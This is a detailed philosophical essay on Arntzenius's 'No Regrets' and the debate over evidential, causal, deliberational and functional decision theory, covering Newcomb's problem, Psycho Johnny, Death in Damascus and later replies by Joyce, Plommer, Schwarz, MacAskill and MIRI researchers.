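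This problem doesn't arise under CDT. Once Mary's causal situation is fixed, each act has a definite payoff, so looking in the boxes can change only her credences in the situations. Her expected later credences equal her present ones, so her expected later causal utilities also equal her present ones. The proof works whenever a causal situation and an act together determine the outcome. If the world is governed partly by chance, they need only determine the chances of the outcomes, provided the new information concerns only what happened before the act.

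Causal situations must therefore be fine-grained, but Arntzenius thinks that not every fine-grained division will do. Harry is 90 percent confident that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox at baseball, and he has to accept one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

If Harry divides the possibilities by which team wins, the Yankees bet is worth 70 cents and the Red Sox bet −70 cents. If he divides them into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet looks better in both cases, since he would win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. The second division is bad because whether Harry wins depends on which bet he chose. Arntzenius suggests that people should normally divide the possibilities into situations they expect to be uncorrelated with their acts. He exempts Newcomb's problem, where the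 contents of the box do correlate with the choice. His suggestion is therefore consistent with his verdict on that problem but doesn't independently support it.

Wolfgang Schwarz objected to the principle itself in a blog post, *Desire Reflection*, in March 2008. In his example, Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket with a 50 percent chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she also has a 0.0001 chance of winning if she doesn't buy one. She should clearly buy one. Later she learns whether she won, but has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whether she won or lost, she will hope that she didn't buy one, because she would then have a dollar more. So she can be certain in advance that she will later hope she made the other choice, even though she isn't irrational. Schwarz prefers a principle that Mary satisfies and that is closer to van Fraassen's original, on which the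 desirability of X, *given* that its later desirability will be r, should be r.

This is a good objection to judging EDT by what people hope about their past acts. Arntzenius might answer that such a hope isn't really regret. A causal reasoner who won would be glad she bought the ticket, since it probably won her the money. He also says that similar cases arise before the agent acts, and these are harder for an evidential reasoner to dismiss. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, describes one with the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000 and a predictor who is 90 percent reliable. The agent may look in the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidential reasoner knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes. She expects to get only $101,000 that way, compared with $900,000 if she takes one box without looking, so she would pay up to $799,000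 not to look, even though looking is free.

### Who ends up rich?

Defenders of EDT can still point out that one-boxers leave with more money. Arntzenius replies with a case in which, he claims, causal reasoners predictably do better. Mary is going to bet on a long series of games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, of which the Yankees win 90 percent. Before each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose the bet. If she reasons evidentially and hears that she will win, backing the Red Sox is worth $2 and backing the Yankees $1. If she hears that she will lose, the values are −$1 and −$2. She therefore always backs the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a bet. A causal reasoner who ignores the announcements and always backs the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents a bet.

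Arif Ahmed and Huw Price made two objections in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012). One is that the example is subtly incoherent, and their argument for this draws on Michael Dummett's work on when someone could coherently believe in backward causation. At the least, the predictor cannot exist for every bettor. Suppose a woman backs the Red Sox when she hears "win" and the Yankees when she hears "lose". Whenever the Yankees are going to win, either announcement would turn out false.

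Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. As Wells explains it, before the announcement a bettor expects to do worse by backing the Red Sox, but EDT doesn't yet favour them. After the announcement EDT does favour them, and by the bettor's own standards it is right to. Red Sox backers gain a dollar more than Yankees backers among people told they will win, and lose a dollar less among people told they will lose. Evidential reasoners look foolish only if one judges the advice EDT gives after the announcement by the average returns expected before it.

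In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz doubts that this reply is neutral. Judging a choice by its expected return on the agent's evidence, calculated from conditional probabilities, is judging it by EDT. He would instead compare people who face the same facts outside their control, and by that standard two-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem. But he admits he cannot justify his standard without begging the question either, and concludes that no argument of this type can settle the dispute.

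The claim about causal reasoners is also flawed. Arntzenius concedes in a footnote that it requires the bettor to have no credences about which bet she will make. Wells shows that if she does have such credences and hears that she will lose, she cannot expect to back the Yankees and also find that the better bet. The Yankees will then win if and only if she backs the Red Sox, so backing the Yankees has the higher causal utility only if her credence that she will back the Red Sox is above 2/3. Like an evidential reasoner, she would pay a small fee to silence the predictor.

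Wells thinks a different example succeeds. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for nothing or pointlessly pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has guessed whether she will pay, and he controls a light. He turns it on if the box has the check and he expects her not to pay, and off if it has the invoice and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin. Once she sees whether the light is on or off, paying is good evidence of a check either way, so an evidential reasoner who looks will pay. Foreseeing this, she gives up $2,000 for the right not to look and then takes the box for nothing. On average she loses $1,000, while a causal reasoner looks, takes the box for nothing and gains $1,000. Since the coin gives everyone the same chance of a check, Wells argues that unequal opportunities cannot explain the difference. Weatherson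 (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, also describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse, but he draws the more modest lesson that almost any two theories will each do better than the other in some cases.

Arntzenius adds a simpler example in which the boxes are transparent and the predictor rewards people who still take only one. These people get rich, but he calls their choice insane. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, replies that the choice makes sense if one compares the effects of using different decision theories rather than those of different acts. Greene is answering a different question from Arntzenius, who assumes that rationality concerns the act.

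### Psycho Johnny

Arntzenius takes another problem for CDT more seriously. In 2007 Andy Egan published several cases in which choosing an act is evidence that the act will turn out badly. In one, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he thinks probably only a psychopath would press it. Plommer (2015) writes in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Egan rejected CDT because of such cases but offered no theory to replace it.

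In Arntzenius's version, Johnny would like all psychopaths dead but doesn't want to die himself. Pushing the button is worth −100 to him if he is a psychopath and 10 if he is not, and not pushing is worth 0 either way. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01. It would be 0.9 given that he pushes and 0 given that he doesn't. The causal utility of pushing is therefore

0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

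which makes pushing the better act. But suppose he decides to push and becomes sure that he will. His credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9, and the causal utility of pushing falls to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. (Arntzenius prints −80, a slip that does not affect the argument.) Now he would rather not push. If he becomes sure that he won't, he also becomes sure that he is not a psychopath, and pushing is worth 10. He will regret either decision as soon as he has made it. Philosophers call this decision instability.

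Arntzenius has no strong intuition that pushing is wrong. Johnny might reasonably ignore what pushing would reveal about him, just as a two-boxer ignores what her choice reveals about the boxes. But the regret bothers Arntzenius. It doesn't occur in the standard Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer who becomes sure of her choice still prefers it.

Plommer warns against confusing this complaint with the earlier one against EDT, and Johnny's numbers show why. His credences imply that he initially thinks it 1/90 likely that he will push. The causal utility he expects pushing to have once he knows what he will do is

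1/90 × (−89) + 89/90 × 10 = 8.9

which is exactly its present value. CDT thus satisfies Weak Desire Reflection even here, while violating the maxim that the principle was meant to capture. Someone could accept the argument against EDT and still deny that Johnny's regret is a sign of irrationality.

Arntzenius notes that evidential reasoners avoid such regret if all they learn from deciding is what they will do, and their credences conditional on each act stay the same. If deliberation can change those conditional credences, they too may regret a decision as soon as they have made it.

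### Deliberating to an equilibrium

The solution comes mainly from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* appeared in 1990. Arntzenius describes the rest of his own paper as little more than an exposition of Skyrms's work. On this model, Johnny doesn't jump from finding that pushing looks better to being certain that he will push. He only becomes somewhat more confident of it. He then adjusts his credence that he is a psychopath, recalculates the causal utilities and repeats the process. If p is his credence that he will push, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9p, and pushing has a causal utility of 10 − 99p:

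| Credence in pushing | Credence in being a psychopath | Causal utility of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/90 | 1% | 8.9 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 5.05 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.1 |
| 10/99 | 1/11 | 0 |
| 15% | 13.5% | −4.85 |

He has reason to raise his credence that he will push if it is below 10/99, and to lower it if it is above. At 10/99, his deliberational equilibrium, both acts have a causal utility of 0 and he has no reason to change it.

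The paper gives different figures, 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath. At those credences, pushing still has a causal utility of 1, so Johnny would keep raising his credence that he will push. Arntzenius seems to have correctly calculated 10/110 as the credence for being a psychopath, then mistakenly assigned it to pushing. His footnote to the passage only credits Paul Weirich with a similar idea in 1985.

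Deliberational decision theory requires a rational person's credences to be in equilibrium at the end of deliberation. In the causal version, which Arntzenius favours, she may raise her credence only in acts whose causal utility exceeds that of the status quo, and she must raise her total credence in those acts. The utility of the status quo is the average causal utility of all her acts, weighted by her current credences in them. The evidential version uses evidential utilities instead. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes has a higher causal utility than the status quo until she is certain of taking both, so she still takes both boxes under the causal version.

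It is less clear what Johnny should do with a credence of 10/99 that he will push. Game theorists speak of mixed decisions, in which a player chooses each act with a certain probability. People rarely have a chance device for doing this, such as one that would push Johnny's button with probability 10/99, and anyone who did would face a different decision problem, with infinitely many settings to choose from. Arntzenius therefore tentatively suggests that a mixed decision is just the credences a person has about which act they will choose when deliberation ends.

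Arntzenius admits that this is "odd, to say the least", because the theory then evaluates credences in acts and not the acts themselves. Once Johnny reaches equilibrium, the theory provides no grounds for criticizing him whether or not he pushes the button. That is a serious drawback of this way of avoiding regret, since most people turn to decision theory to find out what to do. Johnny also becomes about nine times as confident that he is a psychopath just from thinking about the button.

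### Does an equilibrium always exist?

Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem to show that at least one equilibrium exists if there are finitely many acts and situations and the updating rule is continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the credences fed into it make only small changes in the result. The rule maps each possible set of credences to another. These sets form a space that is finite-dimensional, convex (the line segment between any two points stays inside it) and compact (closed and bounded). By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from such a space to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and the credences at that point are in equilibrium. Johnny's case doesn't require the theorem, because the rule raises a credence of 0 in pushing and lowers a credence of 1, so if it is continuous, it must leave some credence in between unchanged.

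Continuity rules out a predictor who pays a fortune if the agent's final credences in her acts are all strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing if they are all 0 or 1. Arntzenius answers that the laws of our world are probably continuous, in which case no physical system could be such a predictor.

Arntzenius calls the story of step-by-step adjustment a "crutch", because an ideally rational person would never have had the wrong credences and so is always in equilibrium. This matters when there are several equilibria. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $10 in box A if he expects Mary to take A and $5 in box B if he expects her to take B, and she may take only one. Being certain that she will take A is an equilibrium, and so is being certain that she will take B. A gradual deliberator could end up at either, depending on where she started. Arntzenius also requires that no other equilibrium have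 a higher utility, so an ideally rational Mary is certain that she will take A. In *CDT for reflective agents*, Schwarz considers whether to accept every equilibrium, only those the agent could reach by deliberating, or only the best, and he also prefers the best.

This requirement creates a problem for the Yankees example. A bettor who is told "you will win" has two equilibria: certainty that she will back the Yankees, with a utility of 1, and certainty that she will back the Red Sox, with a utility of 2. Arntzenius's rule selects the Red Sox, as an evidential reasoner would. If she is told "you will lose", her only equilibrium gives credence 2/3 to backing the Red Sox. The bettor who always backs the Yankees was meant to show the advantage of causal reasoning, but she is not following the theory Arntzenius ends up defending.

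### The link to game theory

In a game, each player's payoff depends on what everyone does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of mixed decisions, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only her own. Game theorists usually hold that rational players will play a Nash equilibrium. But a game may have several, and if the players aim at different ones, their combined choices may not form an equilibrium.

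In Arntzenius's theory, each player treats the other players like any other uncertain part of the world. That isn't enough to produce a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each must keep left or right. If one starts out 60 percent confident that each of them will keep left, and the other starts out 60 percent confident that each will keep right, both may become certain as they deliberate and then collide.

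Arntzenius therefore adds several conditions. All the players start with the same credences about everyone's acts and treat different players' acts as uncorrelated. Each is a deliberational decision theorist who knows the others' updating rules and revises her credences about each player's acts using that player's rule. Skyrms proved that, under these conditions, the deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. It makes no difference whether the players reason causally or evidentially, because none of them regards her own act as evidence about anyone else's. If both drivers start out 60 percent confident that each will keep left, both will find keeping left better and become more confident that each will do so. Arntzenius acknowledges that these are strong assumptions. The drivers coordinate only because they started with the same expectations, and the theory doesn't explain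 why they should have.

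## How philosophers and agent-foundations researchers answered the theory, 2009 to 2026

Arntzenius added two requirements to CDT: deliberation should end in equilibrium, and a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, agreed with most of what Arntzenius said about unstable decisions, but thought that CDT already contained the first requirement and did not need the second.

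Joyce works with Murder Lesion, another of Egan's cases. A woman is aiming a gun at a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands tremble. Among people with the lesion, 80 percent would shoot, and they always miss. Among the rest, 10 percent would shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. If the woman's credence that she has the lesion is 0.2, the causal utility of shooting is

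0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

and CDT seems to require her to shoot.

Joyce compares acting on this figure to asking for another card in blackjack without first looking at one's own face-down card. The woman also has free information she hasn't used. Shooting currently looks best to her, which makes it more likely that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion. On Joyce's reading of CDT, people should act on their causal utilities only after taking in all the free evidence about what their acts would cause. The woman reaches that point when her credence in the lesion is 0.25. Shooting and refraining are then both worth 0, and she may do either.

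She knows she will regret whichever option she chooses. Joyce replies that the regret may be unwarranted. At equilibrium she thinks it 25 percent likely that she has the lesion, in which case shooting would leave her 30 worse off than refraining, and 75 percent likely that she lacks it, in which case refraining would leave her 10 worse off than shooting. Her causal utilities already reflect these equal expected losses, so treating the regret as a further reason would count it twice. Foreseen regret matters only when it changes those utilities. Someone about to eat a very hot pepper should listen if an expert warns her that she will regret it, because the warning gives her information about the pepper.

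Joyce holds to this even if shooters almost always have the lesion and other people almost never do. He admits that shooters then nearly always miss, but says that those who refrain nearly always pass up an excellent opportunity. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, find this hard to accept. If the correlation is almost perfect, a woman who shoots with her equilibrium probability of about 25 percent averages −7.5, while one who never shoots gets 0.

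### Whether a mixed decision avoids regret

Arntzenius meant his theory to do better than this on regret. Johnny ends his deliberation about the psychopath button with a credence of 10/99 that he will push, and at that point he has nothing to regret. But he then has to act, and he can foresee that he will regret either choice. If he sees himself push, his credence that he is a psychopath jumps from 1/11 to 0.9, and the causal utility of pushing falls from 0 to −89. If he sees himself leave the button alone, he becomes sure that he is not a psychopath and wishes he had pushed.

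Plommer calls this a serious objection and doubts that Arntzenius has an adequate answer. Arntzenius could reply that his theory concerns only Johnny's credences when deliberation ends. That reply would save the maxim about regretting one's decisions, but only if "decision" means something other than what Johnny does.

Plommer's main complaint is that Arntzenius values mixed decisions wrongly. Suppose an animal shelter will send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. Now suppose you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. Averaging the two fair bets suggests that this arrangement is fair too, but you are certain to lose, because Tom's species determines both which bet you make and whether you win it.

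In Plommer's view, Johnny's mixed decision has the same flaw. At equilibrium, pushing and not pushing are each worth 0, so their average is 0. But the mixed decision leads him to push mostly if he is a psychopath. Its value is therefore

10/99 × (0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10) ≈ −9

and he would rather push for certain, or refrain for certain, than carry it out. Averaging would be correct if his final act told him nothing more about himself once he had settled on the probabilities. In cases like Johnny's, the act itself is the evidence.

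The objection is weaker if a mixed decision is only a state of belief, as Arntzenius tentatively proposed, because there is then no separate act to value. Plommer also thinks the equilibrium credences may be right, for Joyce's reason that a rational person who expects to do what looks best cannot stay confident that she will do something else. But Plommer rejects the idea that these credences amount to a decision Johnny can make without regret. In Plommer's view, no such decision exists, pure or mixed, so rationality cannot require one, and Johnny may either push or not push.

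### CDT without the additions

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks that CDT doesn't need an equilibrium requirement. Under CDT, the best act at any moment is the one with the highest causal utility given the person's beliefs at that moment. The woman with the gun should shoot if she must act on her initial beliefs. If she has had time to reflect that people who want to shoot usually have the lesion, she should refrain, and if she reaches equilibrium, she can break the tie as she likes. According to Armendt, Egan found CDT's advice absurd because he used her later beliefs to judge advice based on her initial ones.

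This has a practical advantage because thinking takes time, and the exact equilibrium can be hard to find when the payoffs and correlations are uneven. On a strict reading of Arntzenius's and Joyce's accounts, a person may not stop deliberating early, though Armendt expects Joyce to make an exception when further thought has drawbacks. Armendt advises anyone who recognizes this kind of problem to "just pick". Like Joyce, he isn't troubled by foreseen regret. The drawback of his approach is that what a person ought to do can depend on when someone interrupts her.

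Deliberation may also bring EDT closer to CDT. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) considers an evidential reasoner facing Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. Let x be her credence that the opaque box contains the million given that she takes only that box, and y her credence that it does given that she takes both. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000x to her and taking both is worth 1,000,000y + 1,000, so she prefers one box only when x exceeds y by more than 0.001. Some defenders of EDT have argued that x and y converge as she becomes aware of her own beliefs and desires, because she then learns nothing new about the prediction from her act.

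Skyrms modelled this by letting the gap close only as she becomes certain what she will do. In his model she can get stuck at a point where the options look equally good and she is almost sure she will take one box. Huttegger answers that she has no reason to stop thinking there, because her act and the prediction are still correlated. If she keeps thinking, the gap shrinks further and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. Huttegger does not claim that this always works, since the theories still conflict when someone expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

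### What researchers at MIRI cite him for

Agent-foundations researchers, who study ideal reasoning and choice for AI systems theoretically, read Arntzenius for a different purpose. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), both MIRI researchers, argue that tests cannot show that a system more intelligent than people would choose well in situations nobody has imagined. They argue that its designers would need to know what choosing well is, and they think neither EDT nor CDT defines it correctly.

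They cite *No Regrets* for the complaint that evidential decision theory (EDT) has agents try to arrange good news instead of good outcomes. In their own example, an AI system that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the system perfectly. He asks the system for $100 million only if there is no scandal and it will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will refuse. Once the system receives the request, paying would prove that there is no scandal, so an evidential reasoner pays to avoid the bad news. A system that pays loses about $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

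Soares and Fallenstein cite Arntzenius again, with Joyce and Ahmed, for the statement that CDT is now the standard theory among academics. They also list his theory among attempts to repair CDT by letting the agent reconsider partway through a decision, and describe the results as largely unsatisfactory. They cite two works for that verdict, but one is Egan's 2007 paper, which can hardly count against Arntzenius's theory because he devised it in response to Egan's cases.

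Soares and Fallenstein's remaining citation is to the 2004 paper on binding, in which they say Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne applied policy selection to an infinite problem. Under policy selection, an agent chooses a whole mapping from observations to acts before taking account of what it has observed. Suppose a blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost him and a trading system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. A causal reasoner who finds that the virus is out will pay, since paying costs less. A system that selects policies will choose never to pay and keep to that policy, so the blackmailer won't release the virus. Policy selection is one of the two main ideas in Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009, and Soares and Fallenstein name the philosopher David Gauthier as an earlier advocate.

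That gives the 2004 paper too much credit, because in it Eve keeps to a plan only if she can bind herself to it. Under policy selection, she would keep to the plan even if she couldn't bind herself. Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which the MIRI paper also mentions, is closer to policy selection.

The comparison with binding is still useful, because an AI system that can rewrite its own code can bind itself, which Eve could not do. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this ability would not be enough for a causal reasoner. Suppose the blackmailer copied the system's original code last week and will base his prediction on that copy. The system could now rewrite itself so that it never pays. But a causal reasoner believes it cannot influence what the copy does, so it sees nothing to gain from the change.

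### Death in Damascus

Later papers from the same group test Arntzenius's theory on a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978. In the story, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death has an appointment with him.

In Levinstein and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. The day before they meet, Death predicted where the man would be, and he must stick to that prediction. He is never wrong. If the man's credence that he will stay is s, his credence that Death will be in Damascus is also s. The causal utilities are:

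- staying: 1,000 × (1 − s)
- fleeing: 1,000 × s − 1

If he is 90 percent confident that he will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. As he becomes more inclined to flee, staying becomes worth more and fleeing less. They are equal when s, his probability of staying, is 0.5005. Each is then worth $499.50, which is strange because he knows that either option will kill him.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use larger sums in the same proportion and reach the same credences. They attribute to Arntzenius the suggestion that the man should settle into a stable state of uncertainty by using a source of pseudorandomness that Death can predict but he can't. This isn't quite Arntzenius's view, since he had doubts about chance devices and tentatively took the equilibrium credences themselves to be the mixed decision. Levinstein and Soares describe his view more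 accurately, as holding that CDT in the end tells people only what to believe about their acts. They find this unattractive because they want a decision theory to guide action. They mostly discuss Joyce's version, though, because they think the differences matter little for their argument. On Joyce's view, the man may either stay or pay a dollar to go to Aleppo and die there.

### The random coin and Mount Olympus

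The next case comes from Arif Ahmed. Fleeing is now free, and someone offers the man a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether he will buy it but not how it will land. If he lets the coin decide where he goes, he has an even chance of surviving. Otherwise he is certain to die.

Yudkowsky and Soares have their causal reasoner refuse the coin, explaining, "I'd rather take my chances with certain death." The refusal follows from causal utility. Wherever Death goes, tossing the coin gives an even chance of $1,000 at a cost of $1, for an expected value of $499. If d is the man's credence that Death will be in Damascus, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − d) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × d, so at least one of them is always worth $500 or more. Under Arntzenius's theory, he ends deliberation sure that he won't buy the coin, because both alternatives are worth $500 at equilibrium.

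Levinstein and Soares present the coin as a counterexample to Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT, and allow that some other version might recommend buying it. Their own case, Death on Olympus, has a wider target. The man may stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for nothing, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If he dies on the mountain he gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to him. His payoffs are:

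| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than both alternatives. Any theory that holds Death's location fixed while comparing the acts must therefore reject climbing, whatever its account of deliberation. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so he gets 500 if he climbs and 0 if he doesn't. The only possible exception the two authors know of is Wolfgang Spohn's unusual version of CDT, on which people should also take one box in Newcomb's problem.

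A causal theorist can answer that Olympus is Newcomb's problem again. Climbing is correlated with a better outcome but doesn't cause it, and wherever Death has already decided to go, the man would do better somewhere other than Olympus. Anyone who takes two boxes for this reason has no new reason to worry about Olympus, so the case is less neutral than presented.

The coin is more troubling, because this defence doesn't apply to it. Buying the coin is better than staying if Death is in Damascus and better than fleeing if Death is in Aleppo, so neither staying nor fleeing is better than buying it in every case. The man turns it down only because he averages over Death's possible locations as if they were independent of where he goes, though he knows that the two match exactly. He can reply that his choice doesn't cause the match, but that seems a poor reason to refuse a coin that costs a dollar.

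### Functional decision theory and its critics

The MIRI authors propose functional decision theory (FDT) instead. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts it. If the man's procedure had produced "Aleppo", Death's prediction would have been "Aleppo" too. He therefore stays in Damascus in the original problem and saves his dollar, buys the random coin, and climbs Olympus. An evidential reasoner does the same. The two differ in the stock-trading case, where only the functional reasoner refuses to pay, because no output of its procedure would affect whether there is a scandal.

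Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why he asked for major revisions when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in such a position again. Under FDT she should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz finds this insane, since she is already facing it. He also disputes the claim that functional reasoners do better. They face blackmail less often, but among people who do face it, causal reasoners do better. He adds that someone who wants to build an agent that resists blackmail could give it CDT and a strong sense of pride.

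His more technical worry is about supposing that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a falsehood. If the procedure in fact outputs "stay", then supposing that it outputs "flee" implies that Death is in Aleppo and also that he is in Damascus. Levinstein and Soares concede that FDT needs a theory of such suppositions and that nobody has a full one.

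The philosopher William MacAskill offers a starker example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent, the last person in the universe, must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note saying that she predicted the agent would take the right box, and so put the bomb in the left. Under FDT the agent takes the left box, although she can see the bomb. This makes sense as a policy, since almost everyone disposed to take the left box finds it empty and saves $100. MacAskill argues that she now knows exactly what each choice will bring and should take the better one. The same dispute arises over Eve's million-and-first piece of apple, but much more is at stake here.

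MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which procedure a physical system is running. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It may be computing something different, or it may be doing the same sums in a notation where the minus sign means "positive". Whether a predictor runs the same procedure as the agent could likewise depend on how one reads its outputs, and the agent's correct choice would then depend on that reading too.

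Whether a functional reasoner pushes Johnny's button depends on how the case is described. Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath consists in being disposed to do things like pushing the button. A functional reasoner then refrains, because if her procedure produced "push" she would be a psychopath. They acknowledge another reading, on which psychopathy sometimes controls people's acts directly and bypasses their reasoning. They model Murder Lesion in that way, and a functional reasoner shoots in that case. Under the same model, Johnny would push, given his initial credence of 0.01 that he is a psychopath.
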